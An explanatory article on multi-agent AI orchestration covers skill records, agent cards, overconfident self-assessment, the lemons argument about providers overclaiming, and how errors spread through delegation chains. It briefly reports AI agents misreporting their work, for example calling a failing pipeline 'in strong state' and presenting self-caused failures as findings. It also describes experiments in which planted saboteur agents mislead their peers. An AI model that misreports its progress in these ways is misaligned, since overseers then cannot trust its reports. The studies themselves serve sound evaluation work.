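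The main test used FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as orchestrator, the system answered 84.3% of the questions correctly for $72.70. ToolOrchestra, an orchestrator trained by trial and error for the same job, got 76.3% for $92.70. The much larger Gemini 3 Pro, used as orchestrator, got 78.9% for $1,729.

On a sample of 100 questions, the small orchestrator scored 85% with its handbook of skill records and 71% without it, and the handbook cut the cost from $122.90 to $9.30. This is much stronger evidence that knowing the specialists improves the result than the flat quality scores in DecisionBench are. The handbook probably helps more here because this orchestrator relies on other agents throughout the task, so its choices have many chances to affect the answer. But the handbook also contains advice on when to search and when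 to write code, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 14-point gain comes from choosing better agents.

Keeping skill records can also stop an orchestrator from relying too heavily on one model. In a separate test on nine sets of questions, a trained router called Router-R1 sent 98% of its calls to one large model, Llama 3.1 70B. With skill records, the most-used model received 45% of calls and Llama received 15%. Average accuracy on seven of those sets also rose from 41.6% to 47.4%, at about three-quarters of the cost.

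The records can also be reused. A handbook learned with one small orchestrator raised the scores of several others by 15 to 24 points without further training, so an overseer could replace the orchestrator and keep the handbook.

However, the formula for choosing an agent gives no bonus to agents whose estimates are uncertain. An agent that does badly in its first few tasks gets a low estimate and may never receive the work that would correct that estimate. To keep the directory accurate, somebody has to keep testing every specialist, including those the orchestrator no longer chooses.

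## Can a specialist's account of its own abilities be trusted?

Testing every specialist takes time and money, and an orchestrator may come across a new one in the middle of a task. Relying on a description written by the specialist or its provider is much faster and cheaper.

Agents advertise their skills to one another on pages called agent cards. The best-known standard for these cards is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. In version 1.0, a card has 14 fields, eight of them required, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). A card for the tax specialist would have to include its name, a description, a version number, the address for calling it, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. Each skill has its own free-text description, often with sample requests. A tool description in the Model Context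 Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, is similar but shorter, with a name, a description, and the types of input and output.

All of this describes how to call the agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that neither standard has a field for how often the results are correct, on which inputs accuracy drops, what evidence supports the claim, or when to recheck it. A tax specialist that is right 95% of the time could publish the same card as one that is right 60% of the time.

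A skill's version number doesn't show whether the model behind it has become less accurate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that "a capability advertisement is not a trust guarantee". Under its proposed rules, a provider may upgrade its model without changing the advertised version of a skill, as long as the inputs, outputs, side effects and meaning stay compatible. A new model could return a tax rate and an amount in the same format and be wrong more often. Since providers do replace models behind an unchanged name, as DeepSeek did, a card that was accurate when written can be misleading a month later.

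### Wrong answers with no sign of doubt

If a specialist crashes or takes too long, the orchestrator can detect the failure and try another. A confident-wrong result is harder to deal with because the answer is false but fluent and well formed, with no sign of doubt. In Mittal's example, an orchestrator asks an agent to summarise a contract's indemnification clauses. The agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes good legal prose but confuses which party indemnifies which. It returns a tidy summary, and the orchestrator copies the mistake into the final document.

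Agents can also be confident about work that is failing. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a method for training other AI systems. It wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had not yet compared the two.

An orchestrator could guard against such results by asking each specialist how likely it is to succeed, but this only helps if the specialist can tell.

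### Can models predict their own success?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't, so the estimates were somewhat informative. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

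In a second experiment, failure had a price. A model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, so with a probability of success p, accepting was worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars on average. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that believed it had an 80% chance would expect to earn 60 cents per task, when in fact it would earn nothing on average.

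Models saw the outcome of every job they had accepted, but only some learned from it. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models that improved mainly declined more work, and got only slightly better at picking the right tasks. All of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were broadly rational given these predictions, so the problem was the predictions. A specialist that starts each subtask in a fresh context would not have the record of failures that helped the Sonnet models.

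In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix real software bugs in 499 longer tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

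Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models on 100 harder software tasks (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). A second copy of the same model judged the work, first from the partial record and then from the finished code.

| | A quarter done | Half done | Three-quarters done | Finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
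| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Here confidence fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. It rose again when the judge saw only the finished code, perhaps because tidy code looks correct to someone who hasn't watched the agent struggle. An orchestrator that receives only a specialist's final message is in much the same position. When the judge was told to look for bugs first, the share of failed solutions it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so the judge became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

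Small models seem to misjudge their own abilities most, which matters because orchestrators often choose them to save money. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

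As of late 2026, models are no longer uniformly overconfident. In a preliminary study within Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), agents scored their own work after rebuilding a program. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one especially difficult program, Sol and Opus 5 both estimated about 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Models also judge themselves better on ordinary questions than on long tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's confidence on 200 questions was about as accurate as that of the study's only human tester.

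### Knowing which kinds of task are hard

A card describes kinds of task, and a model could in principle know which kinds it does well even if it misjudges single attempts. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this with models that read images. For each kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, a model saw two examples and predicted how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

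Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their scores. On average, the open models predicted 84% and scored 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their scores by 18 and 12 points, respectively. Because models err in both directions, comparing specialists by their own estimates is risky. A model that is right 90% of the time but underestimates its score by 18 points would report 72%. An orchestrator relying on these estimates would instead choose the average open model, which reports 84% but is right 72% of the time.

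Adjusting each model's predictions to match its overall accuracy would not solve the problem. Kim and Moon tested how well an open model's own predictions identified which of two kinds of task was harder for it. The predictions were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the average results of the other models were right 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86%, against an actual 87%, but the task for which it predicted its lowest accuracy was one of its best.

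Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much the same for language models. On their capability test, a model's description of itself correlated with its results at only 0.06, while the average results of other models correlated with them at 0.83. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. However, the models found largely the same subjects hard, so there was very little for each model to know that was specific to itself.

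This also limits what an orchestrator can learn from other models' results. Those results can show that tax questions are hard, but not which of two tax specialists answers them better. To choose between the two, the orchestrator needs information about how they differ, and a model's description of itself contains little of that.

### A market for lemons

Mittal argues that the problem with cards would remain even if models could assess their own abilities well, because providers have little reason to be honest. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth €10,000, and half are "lemons" worth €4,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will offer about €7,000, the average value. If owners of good cars won't sell for that, they leave the market, and only lemons remain.

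Applied to agents, the argument goes like this:

1. Callers see what a provider claims about its agent, but not how reliable the agent is.
2. Claims cost nothing, so an unreliable provider can copy a reliable one's card.
3. Callers therefore have to give everyone who advertises a skill the same, average level of trust.
4. Reliability costs money, for instance for better models and more testing, but a provider that pays for it gets no more work than one that doesn't.
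5. Reliable providers stop paying or leave. The average falls, and the market declines towards its worst agents.

If a share λ of agents is reliable, with success rate r_H, and the rest have the lower rate r_L, a caller who can't tell them apart should expect

λ r_H + (1 − λ) r_L.

If half the agents are at 92% and half at 55%, the average is 73.5%. One provider's improvement hardly changes that average, so the provider bears the whole cost and gains almost nothing. When every provider reasons this way, λ, the share of agents at 92%, falls to zero and callers get 55%.

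Honest claims can pay if false ones become expensive. Let g be what an unreliable provider gains when callers believe it is reliable, and c the extra cost of keeping up that belief, such as the cost of passing tests it isn't good enough for or the work it loses when someone catches it. Then honesty is the better policy when

c > g.

The provider profits from the false claim if it brings in €1,000 of extra work and costs €300 to keep up, but loses money if keeping it up costs €1,500. This simple example assumes that reliable agents can prove their reliability for free. If proof costs them too much, they won't provide it either.

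Part of c comes from future business. Mittal estimates the value of what an exposed provider loses as roughly

δ / (1 − δ) · p · g,

where p is the chance of getting caught in each period and δ is how much the provider values the next period compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, the loss exceeds g only if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A bad translation might well come to light that often. A wrong withholding-tax figure may stay hidden for years, so the threat of losing future work would do little to keep a tax specialist's provider honest.

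Mittal supports the argument with a simulation rather than new measurements. When he ran it with the success rates above, the market collapsed within a few rounds. He chose those numbers himself and no language model took part, so the simulation shows that the argument is consistent. Whether the argument describes real agents depends on its premises.

The first two premises fit agent cards well. Callers can also consult public claims and leaderboards, but these did not help DecisionBench's orchestrators choose. The fourth premise is more doubtful because companies that make large models also sell them directly to people and businesses, so they have good reasons to improve them even if agent cards provide no incentive. There is also little market to observe so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards. Private directories may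 hold many more, but for now the decline is a prediction.

Mittal's proofs also assume that providers know how reliable their agents are, though elsewhere he describes overclaiming as an honest report of a mistaken belief. A penalty can deter a provider that knows its claim is false, but a provider that believes its claim has no reason to change it until it sees evidence. For cards that models write about themselves, the experiments on self-prediction support the mistaken-belief explanation. A company that writes a card for its agent could test the agent first, so it might overclaim out of ignorance, indifference or a wish for more business.

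### When one company controls every specialist

Suppose a single company builds the orchestrator, the translator, the clause extractor and the tax calculator. The specialists don't compete for income, none of them can leave, and the company can inspect and test them all. Mittal's argument then mostly fails, because nobody gains from a false claim. (Departments that get money according to how often others use their agents might bring the incentive back.)

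The company can still be wrong about its specialists. A developer may describe the tax calculator as "expert in international taxation" without having tried it on Brazil, and the orchestrator will treat that description the same way it treats an outside specialist's card. If the calculator runs on another company's model, that company may also change it without notice. The company using the calculator needs tests and up-to-date records, but not penalties.

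It can also train its specialists to recognise their limits, which an outside caller usually can't. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. Rewarding good decisions raised Qwen3-4B's decision score on maths questions from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale that weights both choices equally, without reducing its ability to solve them. Training it on the correct decisions instead left it with 13% of that ability. When Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy, the models learned how accurate they were overall but still couldn't tell which new kinds of task would be hard for them.

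The head of purchasing doesn't control any of these specialists. She buys the whole system from the company and can't see how reliable it is, so for her the lemons argument may still apply to the orchestrator.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Mittal proposes that a card should give a success rate, the test behind it, the test's size and date, the model version, the conditions under which accuracy drops, and an expiry date for the claim. His example is an agent that summarises indemnification clauses with 91% reliability, does worse on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and has a profile valid for thirty days. An orchestrator could use this profile to avoid giving the agent a whole forty-page contract at once.

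Measured results do seem to help. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among models for 2,919 programming tasks. The average score rose from 41.4% to 47.7% when Claude could see how the models had done on earlier tasks of each type. Telling it only the task type did not improve the score.

But the provider chooses which test to publish, so it could run five and report only the best. Even an honest result from a small test is uncertain. The expiry date limits how old the evidence can be, but the provider may replace the model the day after publishing the profile. Mittal proposes that a new version cancel the old evidence, which works only if the provider announces the change.

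**Test tasks with known answers.** Before handing over the real contract, the orchestrator could test the specialist on a clause whose correct reading it already knows. According to Mittal, this takes one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task, but a single test is weak evidence. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 92% or 55%. Passing one test raises the chance that it is the 92% agent only to 63%. Passing five out of five would raise that chance to 93%, but a 92% agent would fail at least one of the five about a third of the time.

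The tests also have to resemble the work. The firm knows how the tax on its German licence turned out, but that is little help in judging answers about Brazil. Where nobody has the answers, the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers may give a rough indication of its weaknesses. Kim and Moon found that, with just five unmarked questions of each kind, these probabilities reflected a model's particular weaknesses better than its predictions did. The relationship was still weak, with an average correlation of 0.26 for the probabilities and 0.12 for the predictions, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

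In third-party attestation, an independent tester examines an agent once and signs the result, so each caller doesn't have to repeat the work but does have to trust the tester. Mittal suggests that testers publish a complete record of each test, so that anyone can rerun it, and deposit money that they lose if they inflate a result. Rerunning a test can expose invented results, but it can't show that the tester chose easy questions to please a paying provider. Some tests also can't be repeated, because the questions are private or the answers vary from run to run.

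Existing proposals often certify an agent's identity rather than its abilities. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of registries and certificates with three levels of authentication. All three check the agent's identity and registration, but not how well it performs. Similarly, the optional signature on an A2A card can prove who published the card, but not that the card is true. Some providers may deceive callers deliberately, and a valid signature won't prevent that.

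**Reputation.** Callers could record how each agent's work turned out and share the records. This uses evidence from real tasks and gives providers a reason to do good work, since future customers can see their record. But an agent can improve its record by taking easy work. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while agent B does better on both, at 98% and 80%. If A takes 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and B takes 20 easy and 80 hard, A will succeed on 90.5% of its tasks overall and B on 83.6%. An orchestrator that compares only these overall rates will choose A.

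Separate records for easy and hard tasks would fix this, if somebody can tell which tasks are hard. Other models' results could help, since they were good at showing which kinds of task are difficult for everyone. Providers can also start again under a new name after a bad run, or arrange for friendly agents to vouch for them. New agents may struggle to get any work. Results that are confident but wrong cause a more basic problem, because a reputation system can count only the failures that somebody notices.

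## Is expert knowledge used once it is found?

Suppose the orchestrator has an accurate directory and sends the fee clause to the best translator available, but two other specialists disagree with the translator's reading of *valor líquido*. Finding the best translator benefits the firm only if the orchestrator puts that translator's reading in the memo.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well AI teams find an expert and how well they use one. Each team had four models, which first answered alone, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each model then answered again, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

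### One expert among four

Three of the tasks came from psychology. In two, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness. One of these was the NASA moon exercise that Bottger used, and the other was set after a fire on a yacht. In the third task, teams ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers created an expert by giving one member the information behind the correct ranking. They scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position, so lower scores are better.

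The identification gap is how much a team improves when it learns who its expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the informed team still falls short of the expert working alone.

| | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Identification gap | Leveraging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Yacht | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

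On the survival tasks, naming the expert hardly helped, even though the prompt told members to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for a clear reason. Discussion itself wasn't the problem, since teams did about as well as a single expert when all four members had the expert's information.

Pappu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to classify what members said in these discussions. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the light side of the moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. Another member acknowledged the expert's "valid points" but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and student-president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more came closer to matching it. The yacht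 results showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages them to compromise, but they didn't compare these models with versions without that training.

The shortfall also grew as teams went from two members to four to eight. The voting may explain part of this, since one expert has half the votes in a pair and an eighth in a team of eight.

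Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which human groups performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was. Their study included no human groups, and the groups that gave power to their worst member showed that people don't always act on such knowledge either.

### What the 41% measures

To compare tasks with different scales, Pappu and colleagues use the relative synergy gap,

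(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

If the best member gets 80% and the team gets 72%, the gap is (80 − 72) / 80, or 10%. The reported gaps range from 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks. The tests used 100 questions from each benchmark, and the teams included models as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

For these benchmarks, however, the "best member" could be a different model on every question. So the comparison score is roughly what a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever any member had one.

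| | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | Right member every time | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
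| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 20.3% |

An overseer deciding between a team and one good model should compare the team with the best single model. On that comparison, the gaps are only 0.6% to 3.4% on four benchmarks and 14.3% on MATH-500. The reported range also comes from teams that didn't know who their expert was, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to teams that did. When teams were told who the expert was, the range narrowed to 3.7%–24.2%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so most of these differences could be chance.

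The benchmarks also give weaker support to the paper's main conclusion, that teams are worse at using experts than at finding them. On GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling the team who the expert was raised its score by more than the gap that still remained between the team and the expert. This hint was unusually good, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking who had answered it correctly, while a real directory can at best show who is usually right. The evidence that using expertise is harder than finding it therefore comes mostly from the ranking tasks, which used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

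Discussion did spread some knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote without discussion scored 14%, half of what teams scored after talking.

### When compromise helps

In another experiment, no member had expert information, but the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results on both survival tasks hardly suffered. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's knowledge. They didn't test a saboteur that the team believed to be its expert, as a specialist with a false agent card would be.

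How far an orchestrator should defer to its supposed expert depends on how good its directory is. Suppose a clause has two possible readings. One specialist is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 79%

of the time. Following the best specialist would be right 90% of the time, and even when both of the others disagree with it, the best specialist is right in 80% of cases. But if the directory names the wrong specialist, following it is right only 60% of the time. With q as the chance that the directory names the best one, deferring beats voting when

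0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.79,

which requires q to be above about 64%. In DecisionBench, orchestrators never sent more than 29.5% of their scored delegations to the top specialist, though they had ten candidates to choose from and not three.

### One agent decides alone

The members of these teams were equals, and each had a vote. An orchestrator doesn't have to win a vote, so it can copy a specialist's answer. A similar approach worked best on the moon task. Pappu and colleagues used a program to search for a better prompt, and the one the program found told members to "copy the expert exactly". That prompt cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. An orchestrator's software could put the tax specialist's figure in the memo unchanged, without relying on a prompt.

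Copying doesn't help when specialists give conflicting answers and the orchestrator can't determine which is correct. The software may not help much either. *Context Cartography* (2026) examines a subagent system in which the results sit side by side in the orchestrator's context, with no explicit mechanism for merging them or removing duplicates, so the model has to sort them out as it writes. SwarmBench's orchestrators also got their lowest scores for combining results.

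The closest test of a lone decision-maker is in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026). One agent read a question and five other agents' answers and reasons, then gave the final answer. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were wrong. Gemma3 12B got fewer than 10% of answers right when all five were wrong.

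Longer wrong arguments did more damage than short ones, much as groups see their more talkative members as more expert. Wrong answers from more capable models also did more damage. An orchestrator might therefore be most easily misled by its most capable specialist.

The test is harsh because real specialists seldom collude, and an agent with no information about its peers has some reason to follow five that agree. Ko and colleagues didn't give the deciding agent its peers' track records, so they didn't test whether a good directory would protect it. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, though a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

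A model can also side with a wrong majority when a correct answer is available. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a model as a judge choosing among several agents' solutions. When most agents were wrong but at least one was right, the judge found the right answer in only 6.7% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but in 72.7% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Solving the problem afresh worked in 34.7% of the GSM8K cases and 3.6% of the AMC ones.

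A method that examined where the solutions diverged did much better, at 65.4% and 81.8%. It also kept the right answer in over 90% of cases where the majority was correct. For the supplier contract, this would mean going back to the first disagreement, which is the meaning of *valor líquido*, before comparing any totals, because the totals may all be calculated correctly from different readings of the term.

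Wrong majorities may be fairly uncommon in practice. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 728 of 15,601 audits of medical agent teams (about 4.7%). But this is a share of all audits, and many of them probably had no correct minority to suppress.

A model that combines results can also give a lone dissenter too much weight. In *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialists recommended how to handle requests in institutional settings, and another model made the final decision. That model generally escalated routine cases more often than a majority vote on the same recommendations would have. In one example, a single specialist's concern about oversight outweighed two recommendations to cooperate. The comparison leaves out cases where all three specialists disagreed, because a vote can't settle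 those. Still, it suggests that orchestrators don't simply follow the majority, and that telling one to pay more attention to minority views could make some decisions worse.

### Facts that nobody passes on

An orchestrator can't use knowledge that its specialists leave out of their messages. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks like those psychologists give to human groups. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so the other two destinations look better. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge on one route, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel on the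 other route, and the fourth knows that a massive fire blocks the truck. The agents must combine these facts to see that both routes are unsafe. North Hill, which people can still reach by road, is the right choice.

Across 15 models, groups answered 30.1% of these tasks correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7%. The best group, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, scored 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% when a single agent had all the facts, a larger gap than for people despite its higher individual accuracy.

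Li and colleagues then tested where the failure occurred, using 18 tasks.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share a few facts and a reason for doubt, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Agents disclose everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once every agent had the facts, the agents combined them almost perfectly. Pappu and colleagues' teams wasted what their experts knew, but they also did well when every member had the expert's information. Perhaps models use evidence well when they have all of it but use someone else's conclusion badly, which would explain both results. If so, an orchestrator should ask the translator for its verdict, the wording of the clause and the case for each reading. This is an inference from two different experiments, neither of which had an orchestrator.

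An orchestrator that divided the documents knows who received which ones, so it can ask for what is missing. Li and colleagues' agents lacked this advantage because they didn't know that they had different information. *Consilience* (2026) develops a controller for this kind of discussion. The controller decides when to ask for missing evidence, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop.

Asking for everything isn't always practical. A forty-page contract contains far more facts than one of these tasks, and sending them all back would defeat the purpose of separate contexts. In the method that got GPT-4.1 to 80%, each agent shared only one or two facts that mattered to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. An orchestrator could put that request in every specialist's instructions.

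### Preferring its own work

An orchestrator that has already drafted an answer may favor it over a specialist's. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models for a preference for their own output and found that greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it worse.

Such a preference does the most harm when the orchestrator's own draft needs correcting, and even the newest models' work can fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

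*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An orchestrator that made the same mistake with its subagents would add a false entry to its directory.

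Models also have trouble choosing between two pieces of open-ended work when neither is their own. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among researchers was 77%. Assessing a contract memo is difficult in some of the same ways, because whether terms are "acceptable" is a matter of judgement.

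An overseer could check for bias by showing the orchestrator its own version of the tax section and a specialist's, then swapping the names on them. If its choice changes with the names, removing them should help. But it may also favour writing that resembles its own, even when the names are removed. On several of Ko and colleagues' tasks, wrong arguments from a larger Qwen model misled Qwen-based agents more than wrong arguments from GPT-4o did, even though none of the answers carried a model's name.

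## How do errors spread through a delegation chain?

Suppose the orchestrator gives the Brazilian contract to one agent, which has a second agent summarise the fee clause, which has a third look up the clause's cross-references. Each is right 85% of the time. If the final answer is right only when all three agents are, and their errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is

0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

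Mittal uses a chain like this to show that delegation among three fairly good agents can produce a poor system, even when no step has a visible problem. With ten agents, the chance that the chain is right falls to about 20%. For a chain of three to be right 95% of the time, each agent has to be right about 98% of the time.

Checking each step helps. Suppose a checker catches 60% of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and lets the agent try once more. Each step is then right with probability

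0.85 + (0.15 × 0.60 × 0.85) ≈ 0.927,

where the second term covers errors that the checker catches and the retry fixes. The whole chain rises to about 80%.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the second attempt as independent of the first. An agent that misread *valor líquido* once may well misread it again when given the same text and instruction. If retries succeed only 30% of the time, the chain is right about 67% of the time. Real checkers also reject some correct results. If this checker sent back a fifth of them, and retries succeeded 85% of the time as before, the chain would be right about 73% of the time. Even under the original assumptions, the checker missed about four-fifths of the errors that remain. Many of those will be confident-wrong results, which look correct to every later agent.

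### When agents make the same mistakes

Agents' errors are unlikely to be independent. Mittal argues that agents with similar training and prompts will often make identical mistakes, so even a large majority can be wrong together. He offers no measurements of this, but Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models largely find the same subjects hard gives his argument some support.

Shared mistakes affect a chain differently from a vote. Suppose one task in ten contains a trap that fools every agent, including the checker. On the other tasks, agents err independently and are right 94.4% of the time, so each is still right on 85% of tasks overall. The checker catches 60% of the errors that don't come from the trap.

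| | Independent errors | One task in ten traps everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three, no checks | 61% | 76% |
| Chain of three, each step checked | 80% | 84% |
| Majority vote of three | 94% | 89% |

When agents share mistakes, the unchecked chain does better because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, and one error is enough to spoil a task. So 61% may be too low. But checking then adds 8 points instead of 18, and the vote is wrong 11% of the time instead of 6%. As long as every checker makes the same mistakes, the chain can't get above 90%, however many checks the overseer adds.

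Agents with nothing else in common can also err together if they read the same faulty text. In the supplier example, the clause extractor and the tax specialist both work from the English translation. If the translator has written "net of discounts" where the contract means net of tax, both will probably go wrong, and their agreement is no evidence that the translation is right.

### One false input, or the same one everywhere

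Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared giving a false statement to one agent with putting it in the input that all the agents shared. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and ran three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy.

Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the agents shared the false input, compared with about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. Even the largest Qwen, which was the most accurate before the false input was introduced, lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared it.

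The drop in accuracy also depended on how the agents were connected. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and a shared false input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when every agent could message every other, but only from 34% to 28% when agents worked in a loop with feedback.

Some of the gap between shared and single exposure is unsurprising. If only one agent gets the false statement, the others still have the correct text and can overrule it, but if every agent gets it, each has to use what it already knows to reject it. This is a good reason to give the tax specialist the Portuguese fee clause as well as the translation, assuming it can read Portuguese, so that a mistranslation isn't the only version available.

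#### Predicting the spread

Yu and colleagues also wanted to predict how far an error would travel without having to run the whole system each time. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error injected. A separate model scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. For each agent, REPA then fits two relationships:

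change in input = A × (changes arriving from the source and from earlier agents)

change in output = M × change in input.

A describes how an agent's input picks up errors, and M describes what the agent does with them. REPA tracks four kinds of error, such as wrong facts and irrelevant material, so A and M are tables of numbers. With a single kind of error, each would be one number or a short list. An agent shrinks the error if its M is below 1 and enlarges it if its M is above 1.

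REPA predicts the change in the final answer by multiplying the numbers along each route from the source and adding the products. Suppose a mistranslation reaches the memo through both the tax specialist and the clause summary. On the tax specialist's route, 80% of the change survives the first step and half of that survives the second, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The clause summary's route contributes another 0.3, so REPA predicts that the memo will change by 0.7 times as much as the translation did.

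REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors spread, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, depending on the model. A regression from the injected error to the final answer that ignored the agents in between had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. So measuring agents one at a time seems to reveal which arrangements are fragile.

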